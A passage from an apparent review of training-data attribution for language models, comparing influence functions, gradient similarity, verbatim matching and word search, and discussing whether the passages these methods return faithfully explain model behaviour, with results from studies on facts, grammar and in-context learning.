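The first three accounted for most of the disagreement, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues regard only the last two as errors. They treat the first three as differences between the question the influence function answers and the one retraining answers. They say the influence function estimates how the model would change if it lost one example while keeping its other predictions close to what they are now. Basu and colleagues had retrained their Iris networks starting from the finished parameters, so the first difference cannot explain their results. Damping may explain some of the drop without weight decay.

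This defence helps someone who wants to find mislabelled examples in a dataset, which Bae and colleagues give as one use. It helps less with data evidence, because a reader told that a passage explains a skill will probably think the model would have lacked the skill without it. That is a claim about retraining from scratch, which the influence function does not estimate well. Retraining is not a perfect standard either. Sindlinger and colleagues point to work showing that the effect of removing one example varies greatly with the randomness of training, and that measuring it can miss effects that examples have only as a group.

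More recent methods avoid some of these assumptions by following the training run step by step, as TracIn does at saved checkpoints. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately such methods predict how the loss would change if one example were removed from one training step. The largest avoidable error came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. The table gives the rank correlation with retraining for the usual formula and for the paper's version for AdamW. Each range covers three learning rates.

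| Model and training | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.02–0.53 | 0.09–0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on WikiText-2 | 0.37–0.48 | 0.73–0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.16–0.33 | 0.28–0.67 |

In every row, the lowest learning rate gave the best result. The remaining error also grew with the number of steps between the example and the end of training, because small errors accumulate. Pretraining runs are very long, so scores for text from early in the run are probably the least reliable. Deng and colleagues did not test this at scale, as their largest model has about a billion parameters. They derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining, and in small image networks its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. If it works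 for language models, researchers could print an estimated error next to each passage. But readers now see only the passages with the highest scores, and a correlation over all examples is weak evidence of how accurate the top ten are.

All these correlations depend on the choice of target. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods that score the words of an input sentence. A common test removes the highest-scoring words and measures how much the prediction changes. Ju and colleagues could make any of the three methods come first by changing only whether the test deleted words, replaced them with likely alternatives or substituted a padding symbol. Each method did best when the test resembled its own calculation. Something similar could happen with training data. The influence function predicts the target that Bae and colleagues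 define well, and the AdamW formula predicts the effect of removing a text from a single training step fairly well, but neither result shows that the scores would predict the effect of leaving a text out of pretraining altogether.

### The second link: from the score to the reader's explanation

Even a perfectly accurate score would not explain why a passage has it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* distinguishes the evidence, which has no meaning by itself, from the interpretation someone gives it. Ten passages become the basis for a claim about a model only when a reader decides what they have in common.

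That 2022 framework builds on a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). It concerns text classifiers made of two parts, a selector that picks out some words of the input and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably used nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a film review that mentions Iran and contains the word "disappointed". If the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, it can choose a negative label because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same label. A reader would see a sensible word and never learn about the influence of "Iran".

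The positions of the selected words can also carry information, which no reader would look for. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess a classifier's decision from these positions, without the words themselves. On IMDB, where chance is 50%, it guessed right 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another. They note that the predictor could have used the positions, but that this doesn't prove it did. They propose a standard, *aligned faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to be causally accurate and to work in the way its readers assume.

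Data evidence has the same weakness. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a training example may score highly because it shares some feature with the query that merely occurs alongside the property of interest. A sentence could be influential for "The boy hurt himself" because it contains a reflexive pronoun that matches its subject, or because it is about boys or injuries. To separate these, they also compute the influence of the same training example on "The boy hurt herself", and subtract:

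ΔI(*z*) = I(*z*, correct sentence) − I(*z*, incorrect sentence)

The subtraction should mostly cancel the influence of whatever the two sentences share, leaving the influence on the choice of pronoun. A similar subtraction for film reviews would compare a passage's influence on "good" and on "bad" in the same gap. Passages that only make both label words more likely would then lose most of their score. The subtraction narrows what the reader can reasonably say about a passage, but "himself" and "herself" may still differ in several other ways, such as how common each word is.

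### The argument from plausibility

Many people will still feel that evidence which looks right probably is right. Their reasoning might go as follows:

1. The model relies on patterns that are relevant to the task.
2. People recognise such patterns when they see them.
3. So evidence that looks sensible to people is probably faithful.

Ju and colleagues accept part of this argument. Gradient methods use no human annotations of what matters, so if their results resemble what people would choose, the resemblance may well come from the model. But Ju and colleagues deny that human explanations can be treated as the correct answers when evaluating a method, and one of their experiments shows why the first premise is unreliable.

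They trained BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, and it answered 65.7% correctly. They then deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and answer options. BERT gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person would point to the question when explaining an answer, but an accurate explanation of many of BERT's answers would hardly mention it. Deleting the question did change the answer in the remaining 36% of cases, and larger models may depend less on such shortcuts. Still, the first premise needs checking for each model and task. It is especially doubtful when the model is wrong, which is often when people most want an explanation.

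The second premise can fail in two ways. A reader can miss a pattern that matters, as in the Iran example, or see one that isn't there. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the second failure with a 1944 experiment in which participants attributed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes. A reader who knows that ten passages are supposed to explain a sentiment classifier will probably find some sentiment in them.

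Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The premises suggest that faithful evidence usually looks sensible, but the argument depends on sensible-looking evidence usually being faithful. That is true only if text that did not influence the model seldom looks sensible.

### How much a "sensible" verdict is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate texts influenced a behaviour and the other 900 are controls matched by topic. Readers call 80% of the influential texts and 70% of the controls sensible, which is 80 influential texts and 630 controls. The chance that a text they call sensible is influential is therefore 80/710, or about 11%, compared with 10% before anyone read it.

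The result depends mainly on the share of controls that readers approve, so the 80% figure alone is not enough to judge it. The next table changes only that share and keeps the other illustrative figures fixed.

| Controls called sensible | Chance that an approved text is influential |
|---|---|
| 70% | 11% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 90% |

Reading more passages helps only modestly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method has found ten influential texts and a 90% chance that it has found ten controls. If readers approve all ten, and each verdict is independent, the chance that the texts are influential rises to about 30%. But the verdicts are unlikely to be independent, because the same formula chose all ten texts and may tend to select a style or topic that readers like.

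The control examples also have to resemble what the method would return if it were wrong. Random web pages would be a poor control for passages about films, because most readers would reject them at once, making the method look better than it is. Han and Tsvetkov had no such control when they read ORCA's examples, so their approval of the hidden words should raise our confidence only a little. The real percentages have to come from studies with human readers.

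### Three automatic tests

Human judgements are expensive to collect, and *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* proposes three automatic tests as minimum requirements. The tests apply to classifiers trained on labelled examples, and to explanations that point to a similar training example.

The randomised-model test ranks the training examples twice, once with the trained model and once with a model whose parameters are random. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the method does not use what the model learned. The test catches methods that compare only the inputs, but passing it is a minimum requirement for faithfulness, because a method can also pass by responding to the model in some irrelevant way.

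The same-class test checks whether the top-ranked training example has the label that the model predicted. Explaining "this is a cat" with a picture of a dog would fail. For the same-subclass test, the researchers randomly merged a dataset's original classes into two new ones and trained a model on those. If cats and frogs both end up in class A, the explanation for a picture of a cat must still be another cat, not a frog. Both tests measure plausibility. The researchers argue that people who see an illogical explanation may stop trusting an accurate model.

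The table gives average success rates over several image, text and tabular datasets.

| Method | Randomised model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of the raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

The cosine similarity of the raw inputs does not use the model, yet it beats the influence function on both plausibility tests. The influence function did badly because it repeatedly ranked a few unusual examples highest, as in the experiment by Barshan and colleagues. Those examples may have a large effect on the model, so a poor result on these tests is not evidence that the influence scores are inaccurate.

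The near-perfect result for the cosine of gradients is also partly due to algebra. For a simple linear classifier, *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* shows that this score is the cosine between the inputs multiplied by the cosine between the prediction errors. An untrained model that gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5 has errors of (−0.5, 0.5) for examples of the first class and (0.5, −0.5) for examples of the second. The cosine between two examples' errors is therefore 1 if they share a class and −1 if they don't. If the inputs are word counts, which are never negative, every example of the test input's class scores at least zero and every other example at most zero, so the untrained model would pass the same-class test almost automatically. This weakens the point that Ju and colleagues concede, because the formula and the similarity of the texts can produce sensible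 results even if the model has learned nothing.

The randomised-model test would be easy to apply to pretraining data because it only needs a second BERT with random parameters. The plausibility tests would be harder to apply because they rely on class labels, which pretraining text doesn't have. The closest substitute for a label is probably the hidden word. The embedding neighbours that ORCA was compared with would have done very well on a test based on the hidden word, even though they added little accuracy.

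Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal. They argue that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. A method designed to convince people will also make the model's mistakes look reasonable. Keeping users from abandoning an accurate model is a fair aim for a product, but Jacovi and Goldberg seem to be right for anyone investigating a model.

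An explanation can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) studied maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier. Classifiers trained to withstand noise tend to produce maps that look better to people, but those maps were not generally more faithful by the researchers' own measure.

### What implausible evidence can reveal

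Implausible evidence seems more informative. If a search for the sources of BERT's sentiment judgements returned ten railway timetables, most researchers would look for a mistake, and they would often be right to. A reader's rejection of a text can be strong evidence that it was not influential if influential texts almost always look sensible. With the earlier figures, where readers approve 80% of influential texts, a rejection lowers the chance that a text is influential only from 10% to about 7%. If readers approved 99% of influential texts, a rejection would lower it to about 0.4%.

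But at least three mistakes are possible. The method may have scored the texts badly, the model may have learned a poor shortcut that the method reported correctly, or the reader may have missed a sensible pattern. Ju and colleagues describe the first two for methods that score input words. Critics had changed a few words in a sentence, found that the prediction stayed the same while the importance scores changed a lot, and concluded that the scoring methods were unreliable. Ju and colleagues reply that the model may have reached the same label through different reasoning. With only two labels, even random reasoning would give the same one half the time.

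A bad method needs replacing, while a shortcut calls for a change to the model or its training data. Reading more examples cannot reveal which problem is present, since the same railway timetables would appear in either case. Kocijan and Bowman were in roughly this position when they could find no pattern in the examples that had made RoBERTa worse.

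## Documents that shaped an answer and documents that contain it

A reader may also reject a passage because it doesn't state the answer, even though the method isn't designed to find passages that do. Researchers use the word "attribution" for two separate things, as Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. *Corroborative attribution* identifies texts that support an output's content, as a citation would. *Contributive attribution* identifies the training texts that led the model to produce the output.

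The running example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page with this figure corroborates the answer whether or not the model trained on it, and would corroborate the same answer from any other model. A text is contributive only if it was in the training data and a model trained without it would have behaved differently.

Most methods measure a training text's influence on an answer by how much the loss on that answer changes when the model is trained without the text. Worledge and colleagues suggest comparing the answers too. Suppose the original answer is 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without the text would output "At least 3,000 kilometers", the text contributed to the content of the answer. If it would output "3,475,000 meters", the text did not, because the meaning is the same. The loss on the original wording could rise in both cases,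 so a text with a high influence score may have supplied only the choice of unit.

Most people who ask where an answer came from probably expect a text that contains it. Influence functions and gradient similarity look for contributive texts, meaning those that led the model to produce the answer, and these may be unrelated to the answer's content. Worledge and colleagues consider this a drawback for someone trying to find the source of a false claim in the training data. A search engine can find a page that contains the same claim, but the page does little to explain why the model made it.

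### Facts: influence compared with word search

Chang and colleagues found that the two kinds of attribution lead to different documents even for simple facts. They tested 5,415 facts with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and retrieved ten passages for each fact from the entire web corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. A second language model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, decided whether each passage stated the fact. Blind manual checks of 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages gave a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. They measured influence with their tail-patch test, which trains the finished model for one step on a passage.

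| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Cosine of gradients | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for sentences selected with TrackStar.

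This doesn't establish that fact-stating passages mattered less during pretraining. The model already completed about 70% of these prompts correctly, so it may have had little left to learn from a plain statement of the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect this is true of the most common facts, for which TrackStar returns a smaller share of fact-stating passages. The tail-patch test also resembles TrackStar's own calculation, since both depend on the finished model's gradients, and this gives TrackStar an advantage over BM25.

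What did the influential passages contain, if not the fact? For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten did state it, and another 40% matched at least part of the name of one of the two entities. (The entailment model identified the fact-stating passages, and simple string matching sorted the rest.) Several kinds of passage recur among the printed examples:

- For the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage is a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.
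- For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it is a biography of an American professor whose first name is Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name.
- For a question about the native language of a man with a Dutch name, it mentions that he was born in Amsterdam, from which the model could infer the language.
- For the claim that Cadillac began in Detroit, it advertises a podcast about comics and has no visible connection with cars.

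The first three could have helped the model guess, but none would be acceptable as a citation. The podcast looks like noise, which Chang and colleagues think is relatively rare. They suspect noise arises partly because the method sums gradients over a whole passage, so many loosely related phrases can produce a high score.

They also searched for passages that supported the answers that the benchmark marked wrong. For 28.5% of these answers, the top ten passages included one that stated the model's answer, and many of the answers were correct alternatives. For example, the benchmark expected "comedian" as Ricky Gervais's occupation, and the model had said "actor". A supporting passage is useful in such cases because it reveals a mistake in the benchmark. Most of the other passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing.

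The passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact more often for larger models and as training progressed. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on texts that contain the fact. If so, readers may find the evidence for future models easier to accept. However, the gap remained wide for the largest model tested.

### Word-for-word matches

Computing gradients for trillions of tokens takes too much compute, so Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, searched for exact matches instead. Their system covers the full training data of OLMo, a family of openly published models. For the largest model, this is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system looks up strings of words in an alphabetical index of the whole corpus and processes a typical response in about 4.5 seconds.

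OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of a response that occur verbatim in the training data. It then keeps those whose words are jointly the least common, about 23 for a 450-token response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25 by their similarity to the user's prompt and the whole response.

Liu and colleagues asked one human expert to rate the relevance of the top five documents for 98 conversations from 0 to 3. A document on the wrong topic scores 0, one on the right topic but in a slightly different context scores 2, and a direct match in topic and scope scores 3. The documents ranked first averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu and colleagues chose the language model gpt-4o and its instructions to agree with these ratings as closely as possible. Its ratings of the same results were slightly lower and had a rank correlation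 of 0.73 with the expert's. The researchers then used gpt-4o's ratings to adjust the system. The expert rated only the early version, so the final version's averages of 1.82 for first documents and 1.50 for the top five come from gpt-4o.

These ratings measure topical relevance. A page that gave the wrong date for the Space Needle could still get a 3 as evidence for a response about it. Exact matching is one of the corroborative tests that Worledge and colleagues list, but a page that put "It is a myth that" before the matching words would also pass. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. But they justify the approach by saying that texts which overlap with an output are likely to have influenced it, a claim they did not test.

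Verbatim matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match, leaving fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

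What a match can explain also depends on where it falls in the response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. A decision presumably takes far fewer words than the reasoning before it, so these figures don't show that copying was rarer in decisions. Still, most of the matches a reader sees in such a response give the source of a phrase in the reasoning, which is no evidence of where the judgement came from.

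### Benchmarks with invented facts

BM25's good results may be partly due to the tests. *DATE-LM* (2025) criticises earlier fact-tracing benchmarks because their supporting texts tend to share words with the question, which makes the texts easy to find with a word search. Real facts also have an unknown number of sources in a web corpus. Two research groups avoided this problem in 2026 by inventing facts and training models on them.

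Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, generated 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about things that don't exist. They continued pretraining nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on the articles and reworded versions of them. Then they asked the models short questions and tried to trace each answer to its article. To make this harder, they wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but lack the facts needed for the answer.

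The best of eleven text searches, chosen separately for each model, put a correct article in the top ten 55.7% of the time for plain questions and 12.0% for indirect questions, which share fewer words with the article. A ranking model trained on known pairs of answers and articles raised these rates to 77.2% and 17.7%. A third method combined text search with a signal from the model's internal states, but about 96% of the gain from combining them came from the text search.

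Li and colleagues did not include influence functions in the comparison, and they caution that a high rank is not definitive evidence that a document caused the answer. Their scoring is essentially corroborative, because it counts any version of the right article as correct, whichever one the model learned from, and always counts an anti-document as wrong. If the models had also trained on the anti-documents, one of these could have contributed to an answer it doesn't contain by making the subject's name more familiar.

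Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested influence methods in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns one fixed value. The functions' names were new tokens, so the model could only have learned the values from these documents. Between 1 and 50 documents described each function, and some training sets also contained distractors, which copied the format of the test question but were about an irrelevant function.

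TRAK, a gradient method related to TrackStar, found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per function and less than 10% when there were fifty. For EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, the figure fell from 70% to 45%. Distractors reduced TRAK's figure to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the functions' names are distinctive words.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way standard methods score a document. Only a few tokens in each document carry the fact, and the average over all tokens drowns them out. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, then

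gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Once the model has learned the fact, it may predict the crucial token with a probability of 0.99, which multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. An irrelevant token with a probability of 0.2 keeps a factor of 0.8, which is eighty times as large.

Yu and colleagues therefore used the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. In one test with distractors, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents found by a plain dot product of gradients from 1% to 100%. Either change alone raised it to only 30% or 35%. The log-odds gradient also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. The largest removal cut accuracy by 8% with TRAK's usual ranking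 and by 40% with the log-odds gradient.

TrackStar's results show a gap between the passages that influence an answer and the passages that state it. Chang and colleagues treat this gap mainly as a real property of how models learn. Some of it could be dilution of the kind that Yu and colleagues found, though the models in that study learned from fine-tuning and gave one-token answers. In pretraining, many other texts can make an answer more likely without stating it, so better scoring would probably narrow the gap but not close it.

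### From shared words to shared themes and procedures

An answer that goes beyond a single fact may have no corroborating document. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters and examined writing, programming, mathematics and role-play. It found that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. The most influential documents for a small model tend to share words with its output, while those for a large model are more likely to share its theme. This finding is qualitative, so it depends on someone's judgement of what a document and an output have in common.

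Grosse and colleagues also found a surprising limit to this abstraction. Influence falls to nearly zero when key phrases appear in the opposite order. Suppose the model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A reader would accept "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as a source for this answer, but that sentence might have had almost no influence on it, because it trains the model to produce the two names in the wrong order. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that surface features drive influence scores. That is compatible with more abstraction in larger models, since a score can depend on both themes and word order.

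Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and gave each model 40 questions of each kind. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation. They used EK-FAC to score how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced each full response, including the working.

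Ruis and colleagues checked whether the influential documents contained the answers by searching the top 100 for keywords and asking Command R+, a larger Cohere model, to look through the top 500. They then checked the hits by hand. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller of the two models studied and for 30% with the larger, which was asked more obscure factual questions. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model, both times spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one. This was not simply because the sample lacked the answers, since a search of a random subset found steps of the working for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

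The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation instead. One is a short JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points, and another is a multiple-choice question about the formula for a slope. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues identified these by hand. To describe the top 500 more broadly, they had Command R+ choose keywords from a list, and it often chose ones for similar arithmetic on other numbers.

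Stronger evidence came from a test that did not depend on anyone reading the documents. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions with different numbers, but there was usually no such correlation between factual questions. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, the correlation mostly disappeared. Similar wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation, although they think some of it came from the format of the working.

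The researchers scored only a sample of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside it. They doubt this partly because the influential documents are intuitively very relevant, which is again an argument from plausibility. The correlations and the control questions are better reasons. Code was also overrepresented among the documents with the most negative influence, so a reader cannot assume that a piece of code helped.

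### Sindlinger and colleagues: removing the evidence first

None of this reading establishes what a model needed in order to learn something. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to find out before they looked at any influential texts, by comparing two GPT-2-type models, one trained on a full corpus and one trained without the relevant sentences. For grammar, they chose four constructions and used a parser to find the sentences containing them in a corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens. Each test item is a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and they kept only the items that the model trained on the full corpus got right and the filtered model got wrong.

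To test facts, the researchers used relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed every sentence they could find that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions, since deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole corpus. They repeated the factual test with a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which contains many more of these facts.

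Using the full model, they then ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence contrast, the difference between a sentence's influence on the correct version and its influence on the incorrect one. The next table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the target property, for the best influence method in each case.

| Target property | Example, with the incorrect version in brackets | Best share of the top ten |
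|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars (all cars) | 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore (I'm playing anymore) | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself (herself) | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Both entities in one sentence | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Both entities in one sentence | 26% |

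Even the low figures are far better than chance. If 50 sentences out of 5 million name both entities, ten sentences chosen at random would almost never include one of them. But a reader who expects the top sentences to state the fact would find that about three in four do not.

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. Gradient similarity without curvature correction was consistently the weakest, so some of ORCA's odd examples may be due to its formula.

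BM25's score of 100% on reflexive pronouns is less impressive than it looks, because the two versions of the sentence differ only in "himself" and "herself". The subtraction therefore leaves a search for "himself", and nearly every sentence with that word contains a reflexive pronoun. BM25 matched the best influence method on "which" questions and did worse on everything else. On facts, the same subtraction hurt it because only the name of the answer remained to search for.

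The contrast between the correct and incorrect versions was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words that need a negation. For the other properties, ranking by influence on the correct version alone gave fairly similar results. Ordinary users rarely have a matching incorrect version, or know which of two versions is correct, so for some behaviours they would see worse evidence than this experiment produced.

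### Are the near-misses errors?

Most of the grammatical sentences that lacked the target property still had a related one. Sindlinger and colleagues looked through them for likely similarities, then counted those automatically using the corpus annotations. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but has a pronoun that matches its subject. For "I'm not playing anymore", some top sentences had only a negation and others only a word like "anymore".

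For facts on Wikipedia, the top ten sentences from K-FAC were classified using text patterns. Only 19% named both entities in the fact, while 66% named just one. Most of the rest expressed the same relation for other entities, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a question about France.

Such sentences plausibly helped. In the test, the model has to rank the right answer above several other candidates, and seeing Paris often in training could make Paris a likelier answer to any question about a city. The accuracy figures also suggest that models can answer correctly without direct statements of the facts. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported well enough to test. The filtered model, trained without any sentence the researchers could find that named both entities in a fact, failed on 261 of these but still got about 400 right. If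 a model picks Paris largely because Paris is a common answer, then sentences that merely mention Paris are the faithful explanation, even though a sentence stating the fact would look like a better one.

But the 66% could also come from errors in the scores. Suppose that 50 sentences name both entities, 10,000 name one, and only the 50 matter. If random error gives 0.5% of the 10,000 scores as high as those of the 50, half of the top sentences will be irrelevant. Known biases, such as cosine's preference for very short texts, would add more irrelevant sentences.

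The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the filter removed many single-entity sentences along with those that named both entities. When the filtered model failed on a fact, the loss of either kind of sentence might have been the cause. Training a third model on data with only the single-entity sentences removed would help.

Other studies of indirect evidence have had mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a second filtering experiment that agrees with Misra and Mahowald's, but also a study by Oba and colleagues (2024) that inserted invented words into the training text. The models in that study learned how to use a word from direct examples but did not generalise from indirect ones.

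The grammatical near-misses seem more likely to be real support, because "his knee" and "himself" both require the model to track the subject. It is better to suspend judgement on the single-entity sentences.

These results come from small GPT-2 models, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each one with a single random seed, although influence scores are known to vary with the randomness of training. They deliberately chose properties that probably depend on specific sentences, so the scores may work less well for more diffuse skills, such as judging sentiment. It's hard to predict how the near-misses would change in larger models. For reflexive pronouns, the share of direct examples fell with more training data and related constructions became more common, which fits the growing abstraction that Grosse and colleagues describe. For facts, Chang and colleagues found the opposite trend, towards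 texts that state the answer.

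## Influence that leaves no pattern a reader can see

Most of the near-misses that Sindlinger and colleagues found shared at least a name or grammatical feature with the query. Other influential text has no visible connection to the model's behaviour, so researchers have had to train models and compare the results to establish its influence.

### Grammar learned from other constructions

Misra and Mahowald found that models can learn phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus that contains none. These phrases put the singular article "a" before a plural noun. Removing more phrases from the corpus suggested that the models had generalised from more common constructions that do the same, such as "a few days". Patil and colleagues (2024) filtered a wide range of other constructions out of corpora and also found that models can learn a good deal from indirect evidence.

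If an influence method returned sentences with "a few days", a linguist might see the connection, but most people would probably think the method had merely matched the word "days". The filtering experiments give a reason to take such sentences seriously, but they show only what a model can learn without direct examples. A model trained on the full corpus also has direct examples and may rely mainly on those.

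### In-context learning and the passages that improve it

A linguist can explain why "a few days" might help, but no one has found a feature of individual passages that similarly explains *in-context learning*. A model learns in context when a few solved examples of a task in its prompt, called demonstrations, help it do better on a new case without any change to its parameters. Ordinary web text rarely looks like a list of solved examples, so it isn't obvious where the ability comes from.

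Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, adapted ORCA to look for the source of in-context learning in OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched 2.5 million passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 3% of its pretraining data. For each of six classification tasks, they computed the task gradient from 500 prompts with demonstrations, then selected up to 2,000 passages in five rounds of 400. They trained OPT briefly on the selected passages and compared it with copies trained on the same number of random passages.

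They also tested the models on prompts without demonstrations. If the selected passages had simply taught OPT about film reviews or spam, accuracy should have risen on these prompts too. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the models were tested on the same task used to select the passages.

| Task | With demonstrations, random passages | With demonstrations, selected passages | Without demonstrations, original OPT | Without demonstrations, selected passages |
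|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 75.9 | 83.2 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| News topics | 73.8 | 75.4 | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| Story endings | 65.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Text-message spam | 46.6 | 64.7 | 44.4 | 43.8 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 66.0 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Checking answers about tweets | 61.3 | 61.3 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

On four of the six tasks, the selected passages beat the random ones by more than one standard deviation. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks, as when the passages selected for news topics raised accuracy on spam to 59.2%. Without demonstrations there was almost no gain, so the passages seem to have improved how OPT uses demonstrations. The results slightly overstate the benefit, because Han and colleagues reported the best of the five rounds and the test data included the 500 examples used to guide the search.

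The spam result needs more caution than the others. The original OPT scored 45.1% with demonstrations, which is worse than a coin toss if the two labels are about equally common. It may have predicted one label far too often, and the extra training may mostly have corrected that. The test without demonstrations is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because demonstrations can change how often the model predicts each label.

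### Three properties that only appear on average

Han and colleagues then looked for what the selected passages had in common. They compared them with random passages in three ways.

The first test compared subject matter using MAUVE, the similarity measure from the ORCA study. On five tasks, the selected passages were no closer to the task texts than random passages were, so a reader would not find that the evidence for a spam classifier was about spam. On film reviews, the selected passages were less similar to the task texts than random passages were.

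Han and colleagues also ranked the tokens in each passage from most to least common and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of frequency against the logarithm of rank. The steepness of this line, called Zipf's coefficient, is lower when a passage relies less on a few frequently repeated tokens. The average was lower for the selected passages on all six tasks, and they conclude that these passages contain more rare words. Since they fitted the line to each passage separately, the result may instead mean that the vocabulary within each passage is more varied, not that more of its words are rare in English.

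The third measure concerns how much the earlier part of a passage helps to predict the next token:

gain = loss with a short context − loss with a long context

If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.2 after a short context and 0.3 after a long one, its loss falls from 1.61 to 1.20, a gain of about 0.4. Han and colleagues used a smaller OPT model to calculate the losses, with a short context that averaged 128 tokens and a long one of 256, 512 or 1,024. The gain was smaller for the selected passages than for random ones, and the difference grew with the length of the long context. This is surprising, because in-context learning depends on using earlier text. Han and colleagues suggest that the selected passages contain distracting material, so a model trained on them has to learn which parts of a long context matter. They add that distant context can also be unhelpful because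 it is irrelevant, and the difficulty of such a passage would not be useful for training.

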